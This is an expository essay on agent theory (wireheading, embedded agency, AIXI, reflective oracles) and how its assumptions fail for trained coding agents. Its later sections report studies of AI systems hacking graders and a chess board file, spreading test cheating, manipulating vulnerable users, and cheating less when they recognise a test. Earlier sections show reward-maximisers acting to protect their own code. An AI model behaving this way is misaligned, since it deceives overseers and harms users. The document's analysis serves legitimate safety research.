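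Everitt and colleagues analyse remedies with diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. Causing an event can be a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the event to the reward. A design that removes the chain removes the incentive, however capable the agent is. The diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. In one design, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by planning to replace that function. The designer still has to make the real system match the diagram, which omits any influence the designer overlooked.

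Bill Hibbard responds to the delusion box by defining the agent's utility in terms of its learned model of the world instead of its observations. The agent then gets utility from the good items the machine makes, and a false count doesn't help. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but notes that agents with bad models will have simpler accidents anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

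### Memory and code that the world can rewrite

A POMDP agent can hold a false belief, but only its own update rule can change that belief. Orseau and Ring drop this assumption in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), where the environment can alter the agent's memory of its past. They show that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal, which can't happen in a finite MDP with discounting.

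Ring and Orseau had already let the environment read and write the agent's program. In a simplified case, the program is either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. The original program can set the box to 1, so an agent that knows its environment earns 1 in each step when its code is intact and 0 otherwise. Maximising reward is then the same task as keeping the code intact, so the agent acts exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, although nobody gave it that aim.

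Learning also becomes riskier. Suppose the environment erases a survival-seeking agent for one step whenever it takes action 0, and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it will never take action 0 again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

An ordinary MDP can represent the agent's death as a state with no further rewards. A change to the agent's program is harder to represent, because the Bellman equation assumes a policy for later steps, and that policy may no longer be in control. In the first stage of their 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring let the agent propose its next program while the environment decides which program runs. In this setting, no reward-seeking agent does as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other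 agent 1.

In the second stage, the environment also runs the program. Let h be the record of the agent's memory contents so far, including its program, and x the next contents. The value of h is

V(h) = Σ ρ(x | h) × [γₜ × u(h, x) + V(h, x)]

where the sum runs over all x, ρ gives their probabilities, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight on that step. Unlike the Bellman equation, this has no maximum over actions, because the environment's rules already determine what the agent will do. The only maximum is over the program in memory at the start, up to a fixed length. Choosing the policy is a single action, as in the largest model of a policy-dependent environment, and the programmers take it. Orseau and Ring add that the programmers are part of the environment as well.

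One example uses the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are on or off and change by a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere can destroy the heart, so a good starting square needs a way to avoid them. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and the rest of the grid may blur or disappear.

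The equation defines the best program but gives no way to find it, and nobody knows ρ for the real world. Orseau and Ring accept that the equation also makes the agent's actions harder to reason about. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that an agent may run into problems of self-reference if it treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment.

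### An agent inside the Game of Life

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, ask when an agent that the world computes is still an ordinary agent. They consider worlds that are universal, meaning that they can run any program, and local, meaning that every part changes by the same rule, based only on its own state and its neighbours' states. The Game of Life has both properties. Each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of the eight cells around it.

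Any finite region of such a world has a finite boundary. The next state of a 10 by 10 block of cells depends on the block and the 44 cells around it, and its state two steps ahead depends on the block and the 96 nearest cells around it. Events elsewhere can affect the block only by first changing the cells around it.

The agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, and it occupies some of the world's cells. Some of these cells hold its input, some hold its output and the rest hold its internal state. One rule computes the output from the input and the internal state, and another computes the next internal state from the same two things. In a learning system, the internal state would include its network's weights, and the second rule would be its learning algorithm.

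The theorem's only condition is that, for some number of steps k, the cells that can affect the internal state within k steps are exactly the input cells. The internal state k steps later then depends only on the present input and the present internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting on a POMDP. The hidden state of the POMDP is the whole grid, the observation is the contents of the input cells, and the action is the contents of the output cells. There are infinitely many hidden states because the grid has no edge, but they are countable.

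The grid also contains the agent's own cells, so the hidden state already determines what the agent will do. To work out what would have followed a different action, we have to imagine different contents in the output cells and apply the rules from there. The agent's actions are free only in this sense, which is enough to define the POMDP.

Being embedded in the world therefore doesn't by itself break the formalism. A controller can be made of the same materials as the machine, obey the same physics, and still be an ordinary POMDP agent, as long as the machine affects the controller's memory and program only through the sensor. The theorem's condition fails when something bypasses the sensor, such as a stray pattern that reaches the internal cells by another route or a power surge that changes the controller's memory.

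Lewandowski and colleagues don't prove that the equivalence then fails too. Every finite region has a boundary, so a modeller could restore the equivalence by counting all the surrounding cells as input, and a power surge would become one more observation. But the rule that updates the internal state would then be whatever physics does to those cells, rather than the learning algorithm the designer wrote. The theorem would still describe a policy, but the designer would learn little about the program from it. Leaks can also run outwards. If the controller's calculations heat the cabinet, two programs with identical outputs can affect the machine differently.

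An agent is limited even when its boundary with the environment is intact. An automaton that stores its internal state in n on-off cells has at most 2ⁿ internal states, so if its input never changes, its behaviour must begin to repeat within 2ⁿ steps. Lewandowski and colleagues define interactivity to measure what an agent can do within such limits. It is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but much easier to describe given its past behaviour. They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach has upper and lower bounds that grow with its capacity, so no agent can reach a level that a larger agent couldn't exceed.

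They also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This follows largely from how they measure interactivity in practice, as the difference in error between a predictor that has stopped learning and one that continues. If learning stops, that difference is zero.

In their experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and tries to act in ways it can't yet predict but can learn to. A policy network with only linear layers kept doing this, and adding layers helped it much more than widening them. A network with standard nonlinear units collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. Lewandowski and colleagues note that their training method may be unstable for nonlinear networks, which could explain part of the difference. The experiment tests continual learning but not the theorem about boundaries, since the agent has nothing outside it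 that could influence it.

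## Agents that must model a world containing themselves

Lewandowski and colleagues proved that a program computed by its own world can still be an ordinary POMDP agent, provided the world affects it only through its input. Their theorem describes the agent from outside, but an agent that plans also needs its own model of how the hidden state changes. If the hidden state is the whole world, it includes the computer on which the agent is planning, so a complete model would have to predict the plan that the agent is still working out. The world may also contain other agents that are trying to predict the agent.

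### AIXI, an agent outside its world

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and plans in it. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take in the agent's actions and print observations and rewards. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ). After each step, AIXI discards every program whose output doesn't match the observations and rewards it received. If only two programs survive, one of 10 bits and one of 13, the shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI assigns it probability 8/9.

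Let ξ(o, r | h, a) be the probability that the surviving programs, weighted in this way, give to observation o and reward r after history h and action a. Up to a fixed last step, AIXI takes the action that attains the maximum in

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, o, r)]

where the sum runs over all observations and rewards. This is the Bellman equation with the full history as the state. AIXI doesn't need states that recur or rules that stay the same, because some program describes every computable pattern of change. But it still assumes a separate agent, since its actions enter each program from outside and nothing in the program computes them.

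AIXI could not be part of such a program anyway. To weigh the programs exactly, it would have to determine which of them will eventually print the observed history and which will run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in general. AIXI is therefore uncomputable, although all its hypotheses are computable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic, because the agent is made of a more powerful kind of stuff than its environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that a world containing a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses, so the usual guarantee that its predictions converge to the truth no longer applies.

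AIXI can still predict fairly well in a world that none of its hypotheses describe. Over its whole life, its predictions are at most ℓ bits worse than those of any program of ℓ bits. Being one bit worse means giving half as much probability to what happened. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI need not assume the world is computable, only that the predictors it is compared with are.

Good predictions do not guarantee good actions. The known results on how much reward AIXI earns all assume realizability, which means that the agent's prior gives the true environment some probability. Without realizability, the agent's beliefs may never converge. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.6, and the coin is in fact fair. The agent is 98% sure of 0.6 whenever heads are ten ahead, and 98% sure of 0.4 whenever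 tails are ten ahead. The lead keeps moving back and forth between these points, so the agent never settles on either hypothesis.

### Four problems for an embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head, and he interacts with it only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the environment she acts on. She is smaller than that environment and made of the same parts. They divide Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping problems.

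| Problem | What the agent has to do | Part of a decision process it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Compare actions when its own choice is a fact about the world | The maximum over actions |
| Embedded world-models | Model a world that is larger than it is and contains it | The states and transition probabilities |
| Robust delegation | Trust a successor, or its later self, that is more capable than it is | The value of the next state |
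| Subsystem alignment | Keep its own parts from pursuing other goals | None directly |

Decision theory and world-models bear most directly on decision processes, because writing down the Bellman equation requires a set of actions to compare and a model of what follows each one. Robust delegation also matters, because computing the value of the next state requires predicting what the agent will do later. An agent that expects to learn better methods can't make that prediction, so it has to trust its later self without it. Subsystem alignment concerns how the agent searches for the maximum. A search over plans might produce a program with its own goals, but the equation describes only the result of the search.

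The five-and-ten problem shows how taking the maximum over actions can go wrong. An agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays it the amount it chooses. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

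Suppose the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". It would then take the $5 and get 5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true can also prove the statement. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

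An agent that calculates probabilities has a version of the same problem. If it is certain that it will take the $10, the probability of any result given that it takes the $5 is zero divided by zero. A little uncertainty about its choice makes the division possible, but the answer may be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left and thinks it could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would have to be broken to go right, so it expects doing that to be a disaster and keeps going left.

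Making the agent try each action now and then, at moments it can't predict, gives it real evidence about both actions. But the evidence shows what happens when an action comes as a surprise, which can mislead an agent whose environment reacts to its policy, as the self-driving car's random mornings did.

### Grain of truth

When the world contains other learning agents, realizability becomes hard to achieve even in principle. Game theorists call the corresponding condition a grain of truth, meaning that each agent's prior gives positive probability to the others' actual behavior. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if Bayesian agents know the game they are repeating, have a grain of truth, and act optimally on their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

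In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) show how easily this condition fails. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player believes that the other follows one of a set of policies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these policies is itself one of them, so both players have a grain of truth.

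If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best response. For example, a player who thinks it is probably facing tit-for-tat might defect once and then go back to cooperating, which none of the listed policies would do unprovoked.

Adding the missing policy to the set doesn't solve the problem. Once player 2 allows for player 1's new policy, player 2's best response may change to one that player 1 has not allowed for. Player 1 then has to add that policy, which may change player 1's best response, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues describe a solution as a fixed point, a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to itself.

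The players also cannot avoid the problem by running each other's programs. If player 1 simulates player 2 to predict its actions, and player 2 simulates player 1, neither simulation ever ends. Earlier researchers had found sets with a grain of truth only for toy examples, and had proved that some combinations of desirable properties are impossible.

### How a reflective oracle supplies it

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles as a solution. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Ordinarily, an oracle can't answer questions about programs that use it, so questions about those programs require a stronger oracle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use that same oracle.

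Each question asks whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. The oracle may also answer at random in some cases where the machine might run forever without an output.

This freedom prevents paradoxes. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time. The machine then outputs 1 half the time, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

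Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to build agents. Suppose action A is worth 0.7 and action B is worth 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The answer is yes if A is better and no if B is better. If they are equally good, the answer may be random, but either action is then optimal.

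The agent's hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with access to the oracle can compute. The agent is itself such a machine, so its hypotheses include environments that contain agents like it. Each agent therefore has a grain of truth about the others. If the agents know the game they are playing, there is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's policy is optimal against the others'.

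### The price of the solution

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues proved that a procedure can approximate one by building longer and longer tables of provisional answers and going back whenever a table is found to be inconsistent. Each answer eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when it has. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agents in this theory still have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

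A grain of truth is also not enough if the agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example based on matching pennies. Two players each choose A or B, and player 1 wins the round if the choices match, while player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 repeats A, A, B forever, and player 2 always plays A. Player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always playing A. Player 2 wins a third but could win all of them by playing B, B, A in step with player 1. Neither player changes its routine, because each began with a strong belief that any departure would lead to a reward of 0 forever. The truth has positive probability in both priors, but neither player ever tests the false belief.

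Thompson sampling removes this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, the probability that any given agent is within a small margin of its best response approaches 1 over time. This holds in any computable environment, even if the agents don't know it in advance. But random exploration may lead an agent to do something it can't undo. Meulemans and colleagues remark that the guarantee still holds after such accidents only because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

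*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction beyond two actions. It also uses the oracle to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. An earlier theory of self-predicting agents required such an agent but did not construct one.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In the theories above, the agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own policy as a free choice. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe", a program that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent updates its beliefs after each observation, as usual, but also after each of its own actions. Before acting, it predicts what it would observe if it learned that it had taken each possible action, and it chooses the action with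 the best expected outcome. Choosing actions this way is called evidential decision theory.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that models itself as part of the world behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent if, under its prior, its own policy is independent of the rest of the world.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between copies of the same agent. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent assigns probability p to its opponent being an exact copy that will make the same choice, and 1 − p to the opponent's choice being unrelated to its own. It expects cooperating to earn 1 more than defecting against a copy and 1 less against an unrelated opponent, so it should cooperate if p is above one half.

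The agent can also learn that it is facing a copy. Meulemans and colleagues consider two copies that play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither cooperates to protect its reputation. As an invented example, suppose each starts with a probability of 0.1 that the other is a copy, and expects an unrelated opponent, when met with defection, to defect in all of the first k rounds with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5ᵏ. Both agents defect in the first four rounds. An unrelated opponent would have matched the agent's moves in all four with probability 0.109, whereas a copy would certainly have done so. The weights are then 0.1 for a copy and 0.9 × 0.109, or 0.098, for an unrelated opponent, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

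If they had started with a probability below about 0.048, they would have defected forever, so the result depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours copies, because a program for a universe with two identical agents needs to describe the agent only once. They prove that AIXI's kind of prior always links the agent's policy to its environment to some extent. This doesn't make a copy the most probable opponent, because an opponent with a very short program of its own may be simpler still.

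Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium to describe the policies such agents end up with. As in a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response, but the agents also share an explicit assumption, which someone has to supply, about how their policies are related. It determines what an agent expects would happen if it took an action that it never takes. If the agents assume that they are copies, each expects the other to defect if it does, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If they assume that their policies are unrelated, the definition reduces to Nash's and they defect.

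### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists, who hold that an agent should choose by what its action causes, reject this reasoning. The two copies decide separately, so defecting earns 1 more whatever the other copy does, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem earns $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done. Cooperating is evidence that the other copy will cooperate, but it doesn't cause that copy to do so.

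One of Meulemans and colleagues' own examples seems to support the objectors. An ordinary agent, with no hypotheses about itself, will also learn to cooperate with its copy if it starts with enough belief that the environment imitates its actions. The belief is false, since both players choose at the same moment, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is right for an agent that is separate from the world it models. Such an agent's choice comes from outside the model, so it should calculate what that intervention would change. An embedded agent's choice is an event inside the universe, and the same program produces both its choice and its copy's. An agent that ignores this predicts the other player less accurately, and two copies that reason causally get a payoff of 1 each instead of 2.

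The two sides seem to be evaluating different changes. If we replace the program that both copies run, a cooperating program earns 2 and a defecting one earns 1. If we change the output of one copy and leave the other cooperating, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Both calculations are correct, and we can't choose between them by watching ordinary play, because two cooperating copies never defect. If each copy tried actions at random, independently of the other, the results would favour defecting, just as the car's random mornings favoured yielding.

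The embedded agent also relies on uncertainty about its own actions. Once it is certain that it will cooperate, the probability of any outcome given that it defects is again zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring every possible history to keep some probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. These conditional probabilities are then defined, but Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example shows that they may still be unreasonable. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that an embedded agent may take any departure from its routine as a sign that it lives in a bad universe, and so never depart from it. They prove that in general environments, suitable beliefs of this kind can make any combination of deterministic policies an equilibrium when agents are judged by their own beliefs.

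### What a computable agent can keep of this

Predicting its own actions does not by itself give an agent a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues cite work by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter on a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together. With AIXI's ordinary computable hypotheses, this agent is still outside its own hypothesis class, so Meulemans and colleagues also need an oracle. They adapt reflective oracles to their setting and construct an alternative that answers questions about a single shared prediction model, including its predictions about agents that use that model. The alternative is closer to ordinary prediction because it gives no weight to programs that never produce an output. But it requires all agents to share a prior and limits how often they can consult the oracle, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead at a time.

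With either oracle, the agents are uncomputable. They also all consult the same oracle, which in effect settles their beliefs about each other before they meet. Two agents built separately would have no such common source. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation, such as a neural network trained to predict sequences, will lack a grain of truth and will update its beliefs only approximately. They don't know whether the benefits would then shrink gradually or disappear. They also leave open how an embedded agent could safely change its own program or goals.

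### A world bigger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is based on a more everyday limitation, that the world is always bigger than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues start from this hypothesis. If the world is always bigger, the agent's state is always an approximation, and the agent has a reason to keep adapting even if the world's rules never change. The errors ε and δ from merging states that are only similar may shrink as the agent grows, but in a big enough world they never reach zero.

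Suppose the workshop machine's fault rate alternates between 0.1 and 0.5 every thousand runs. An owner who can remember the season and two numbers can learn both rates and then stop learning. If she can remember only one number, the best fixed estimate is 0.3, with a squared error of 0.04. If she instead moves her estimate 2% of the way towards 1 after each fault and towards 0 after each run without one, the average squared error is about 0.006. The machine behaves the same way whatever the size of her memory, so she needs to keep learning only because she can't store the season and both rates.

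This difficulty is separate from self-reference. The owner's machine doesn't predict her, and a little more memory would solve her problem. In matching pennies, by contrast, the rules are simple, and the difficulty is that each player's model has to contain the other player. If each tries to simulate the other, both calculations run forever, however fast the computers are. AIXI has unlimited capacity and still has no hypothesis for a world with another AIXI in it. Reflective oracles solve self-reference by assuming unlimited computing power, so they don't help an agent that is too small for its world. Continual adjustment helps a small agent keep up with its world, but doesn't ensure that two agents' predictions of each other are consistent.

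A real agent that models itself faces both difficulties. A program can contain a copy of its own code, but it can't run a complete simulation of itself, because the simulation would have to include another simulation, and so on. The agent therefore has to use a simplified model of its own behaviour, which has the same kinds of errors as its model of everything else. The convergence theorems of Leike and colleagues and of Meulemans and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true.

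## Which assumptions matter for trained AI systems

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its billing software. The agent's developer first trained a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with a reward of 1 whenever the finished code passed a set of automatic tests. The agent has a terminal, a folder of files and a chat window where staff ask for changes. Many commercial agents work roughly this way.

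| Assumption | What it covers here | What fails | Does a larger state repair it? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov state | The context window | Text drops out or gets summarised | Partly, if the summary is good | Acting on the current context loses nothing |
| Stationary dynamics | The tools and tasks of training | Tools, tasks and colleagues change | Only if the agent can tell what has changed | Test results predict later behaviour |
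| Fixed reward | Test results and users' ratings | The agent can change what users approve of | No, because somebody must choose whose standard counts | More reward means a better agent |
| Independence from the policy | Other agents and future training data | The agent's outputs come back as inputs | In principle, but the state becomes very large | The best reply to today's data is the best policy |
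| Separate agent | Tests, logs and graders | The agent can edit them | No, because the larger model recommends editing them | Reward measures the task |

### The context window and its summaries

At each step, the network's input is its context window, which contains the instructions, the staff's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the output of its tools. The weights stay fixed during the job, so the context determines the probability of every next action. Until text drops out of the window, the context is the agent's full history of the job, and a full history is always a Markov state.

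Long jobs overflow the context window. Run and Ding describe the context as the result of a packing step, which selects, retrieves or compresses the agent's past to fit a fixed token limit. Suppose an employee tells the agent never to change the tax tables without asking, and two hundred steps later a summary records only that she wants a rounding error fixed. The summary is not a Markov state, because it could equally have come from a history without her instruction, in which editing the tax tables would be acceptable.

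Two systems from 2025 learn to pack their history into a short memory. *MEM1*, by Zhou, Qu and colleagues, trains a model to rewrite a short internal state at every turn, merging in what it has just seen and discarding everything else. On a task that combined 16 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model performed 3.5 times as well as a 14-billion-parameter model that kept its history, and used 3.7 times less memory. *MemAgent*, by Yu and colleagues, trains a model to read long documents in pieces and overwrite a fixed-length memory after each one. With a window of about 8,000 tokens, it answered questions about texts of up to 3.5 million tokens and lost less than 5% in performance.

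Both systems compute each summary from the previous one and the latest input, as Sinha and Mahajan require of an agent's state. But these agents are given the questions before they start reading, so they can tell what to keep, whereas the coding agent isn't told what the staff will ask for next week. Training by final reward also teaches an agent to keep whatever the training tasks needed in its summary, and nothing measures the summary's error on other tasks.

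The coding agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. This gives it more memory, but anyone who can edit the file can change what the agent remembers. In a POMDP, only the agent's own update rule can change its memory. Run and Ding list the poisoning of an agent's context among the field's open problems.

### Belief states inside a network

A network that predicts well must use its history much as a belief state would, but it need not contain anything that resembles one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for a belief state inside a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it to predict the next symbol in sequences from a hidden process with three states and three symbols.

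Someone who knows this process can apply the belief update after each symbol. Each resulting belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Over all possible sequences, these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's internal activations to the beliefs, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal, although nobody had trained the network to produce it.

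In another of their processes, every third bit is 0 if the two random bits before it are equal and 1 if they differ. The second bit is equally unpredictable whether the first was 0 or 1, but the two cases call for different predictions of the third bit once the second is known. Shai and colleagues found that the network's activations represented the beliefs in such cases differently, even though it was trained only to predict the next symbol. The information was spread over several layers.

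In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied how the network does this. A transformer reads all earlier symbols in parallel, while Bayes' rule processes them one at a time. The researchers found evidence that the transformer's attention layers compute a partial version of the Bayesian update that fits this parallel design.

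A model can also predict accurately while representing the state poorly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on the turns taken in New York taxi journeys. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but they often treated two routes to the same intersection differently, even though both should allow the same continuations. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy could fall from nearly 100% to 67%.

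These studies show that training on prediction can produce a belief state, but sometimes produces a collection of shortcuts that work only on familiar routes. The researchers could tell which had happened because they knew the true hidden process. They couldn't check the coding agent in the same way, because nobody can write down the hidden states of a billing department.

### When work differs from training

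Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned reward in the past. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers of language-model agents usually treat the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for the policy, and don't use it to predict how the world will change and train the agent for that future.

A deployed agent with fixed weights must therefore adapt through its context. Suppose the company updates a tool, and a command that used to preview an invoice now sends it. The agent's log contains twenty successful previews. If the tool had not changed, a longer log would be better evidence, but now an agent that relies on those entries could send an invoice it meant only to preview. Run and Ding note that most existing tests measure whether agents improve with longer prompts or handle new tasks. Those tests don't show whether an agent recovers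 after a change or rejects outdated evidence.

The difference between a test and real work can act like a hidden mode. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on a task where it often took forbidden shortcuts. When the task included an added sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

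The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that the agent recognises as a test estimates its behaviour in only one of the two modes. We can restore the Markov property by including in the state whether the agent thinks it is being tested, since its behaviour is a fixed function of its context. That doesn't help an evaluator who can observe the agent only during tests.

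### Users and ratings

If the developer trains the agent further on ratings from the company's staff, the staff's reactions become part of the environment. The developer might hope to keep the agent from influencing those reactions by rewarding it only for the present step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this approach in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), with a learner that played a repeated game against its own past choices. Cooperating slightly lowered its present reward and raised its next reward by more.

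A learner that maximises only immediate reward should always defect. But learners began to cooperate when an outer loop was added that periodically copied the most successful ones in a population. The outer loop compared total reward over many steps, so it favoured learners that improved their own future situation. Moving learners between environments, so that none benefited from a situation it had created, countered the effect. The incentive to influence the future therefore came from the training process as a whole, even though the discount factor in the learner's own objective was zero.

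Influence can also build up without any training. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues simulated an agent that wrote social-media posts to attract engagement, with its earlier posts and their results in its context. Over repeated rounds its posts became more engaging and also more toxic, though its weights never changed. A test of the first post would have missed the problem.

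In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on feedback from simulated users. The model learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the rest. At that rate, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

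A better state makes the problem worse here, because the model infers a hidden variable, the kind of user, from the conversation. The experiments used simulated users and a model that is small by today's standards, but the incentive does not depend on the model's size.

Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training methods already implicitly determine whose preferences count. Collecting ratings as people use a system comes close to real-time reward, while training a system on a reward model learned from a user's judgements may lock in that user's earlier preferences. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie approves of while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without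 a theory that settles such cases.

### Outputs that become inputs

Agents increasingly read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Cheating meant passing an automatic check without doing the task.

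| What the agents had seen | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, in the first round, with notice that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat earlier, then a new problem with an empty record | 70% |
| An empty record earlier, then a new problem with an empty record | 32% |

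In some experiments Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, and most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. As a rough illustration, if each agent's work reached three others and that 44% applied to each, one cheat would lead to 1.3 more on average and cheating would keep spreading. If each agent's work reached only two others, one cheat would lead to 0.9 more on average and cheating would die out.

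Malenfant's peers made the environment non-stationary by updating their policies. Vaid's agents make it non-stationary even with fixed weights, because what they read changes what they do. Adding the shared record to the state would restore the Markov property, but a developer who tests one agent alone with an empty record never samples most of that larger state space.

Outputs can also return as training data. In *AI Models Collapse when Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a language model on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the collapse depends on replacing the old data each time. When they added each generation's output to the original human text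 instead, the models did not collapse. Farina and Perdomo similarly found that retraining on all past data worked better than retraining on only the latest.

### Graders within the agent's reach

In an MDP, the agent can't change how its reward is computed. But the tests that produce a coding agent's reward may be in the same folder as the code it is supposed to fix. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents solve programming problems and can easily edit the test files or write code that just returns the expected answers. It looks for cheating with hidden extra tests, a check for edited test files and a language model as judge. The judge detected clear cases very well, and the hidden tests added little.

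An AI agent may be able to edit the state directly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game. It hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An older model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs.

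We can fix the model of the chess game by adding "edit the file" to the list of actions. The result is an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy is to edit the file, just as the workshop's controller did best by rewiring its item counter.

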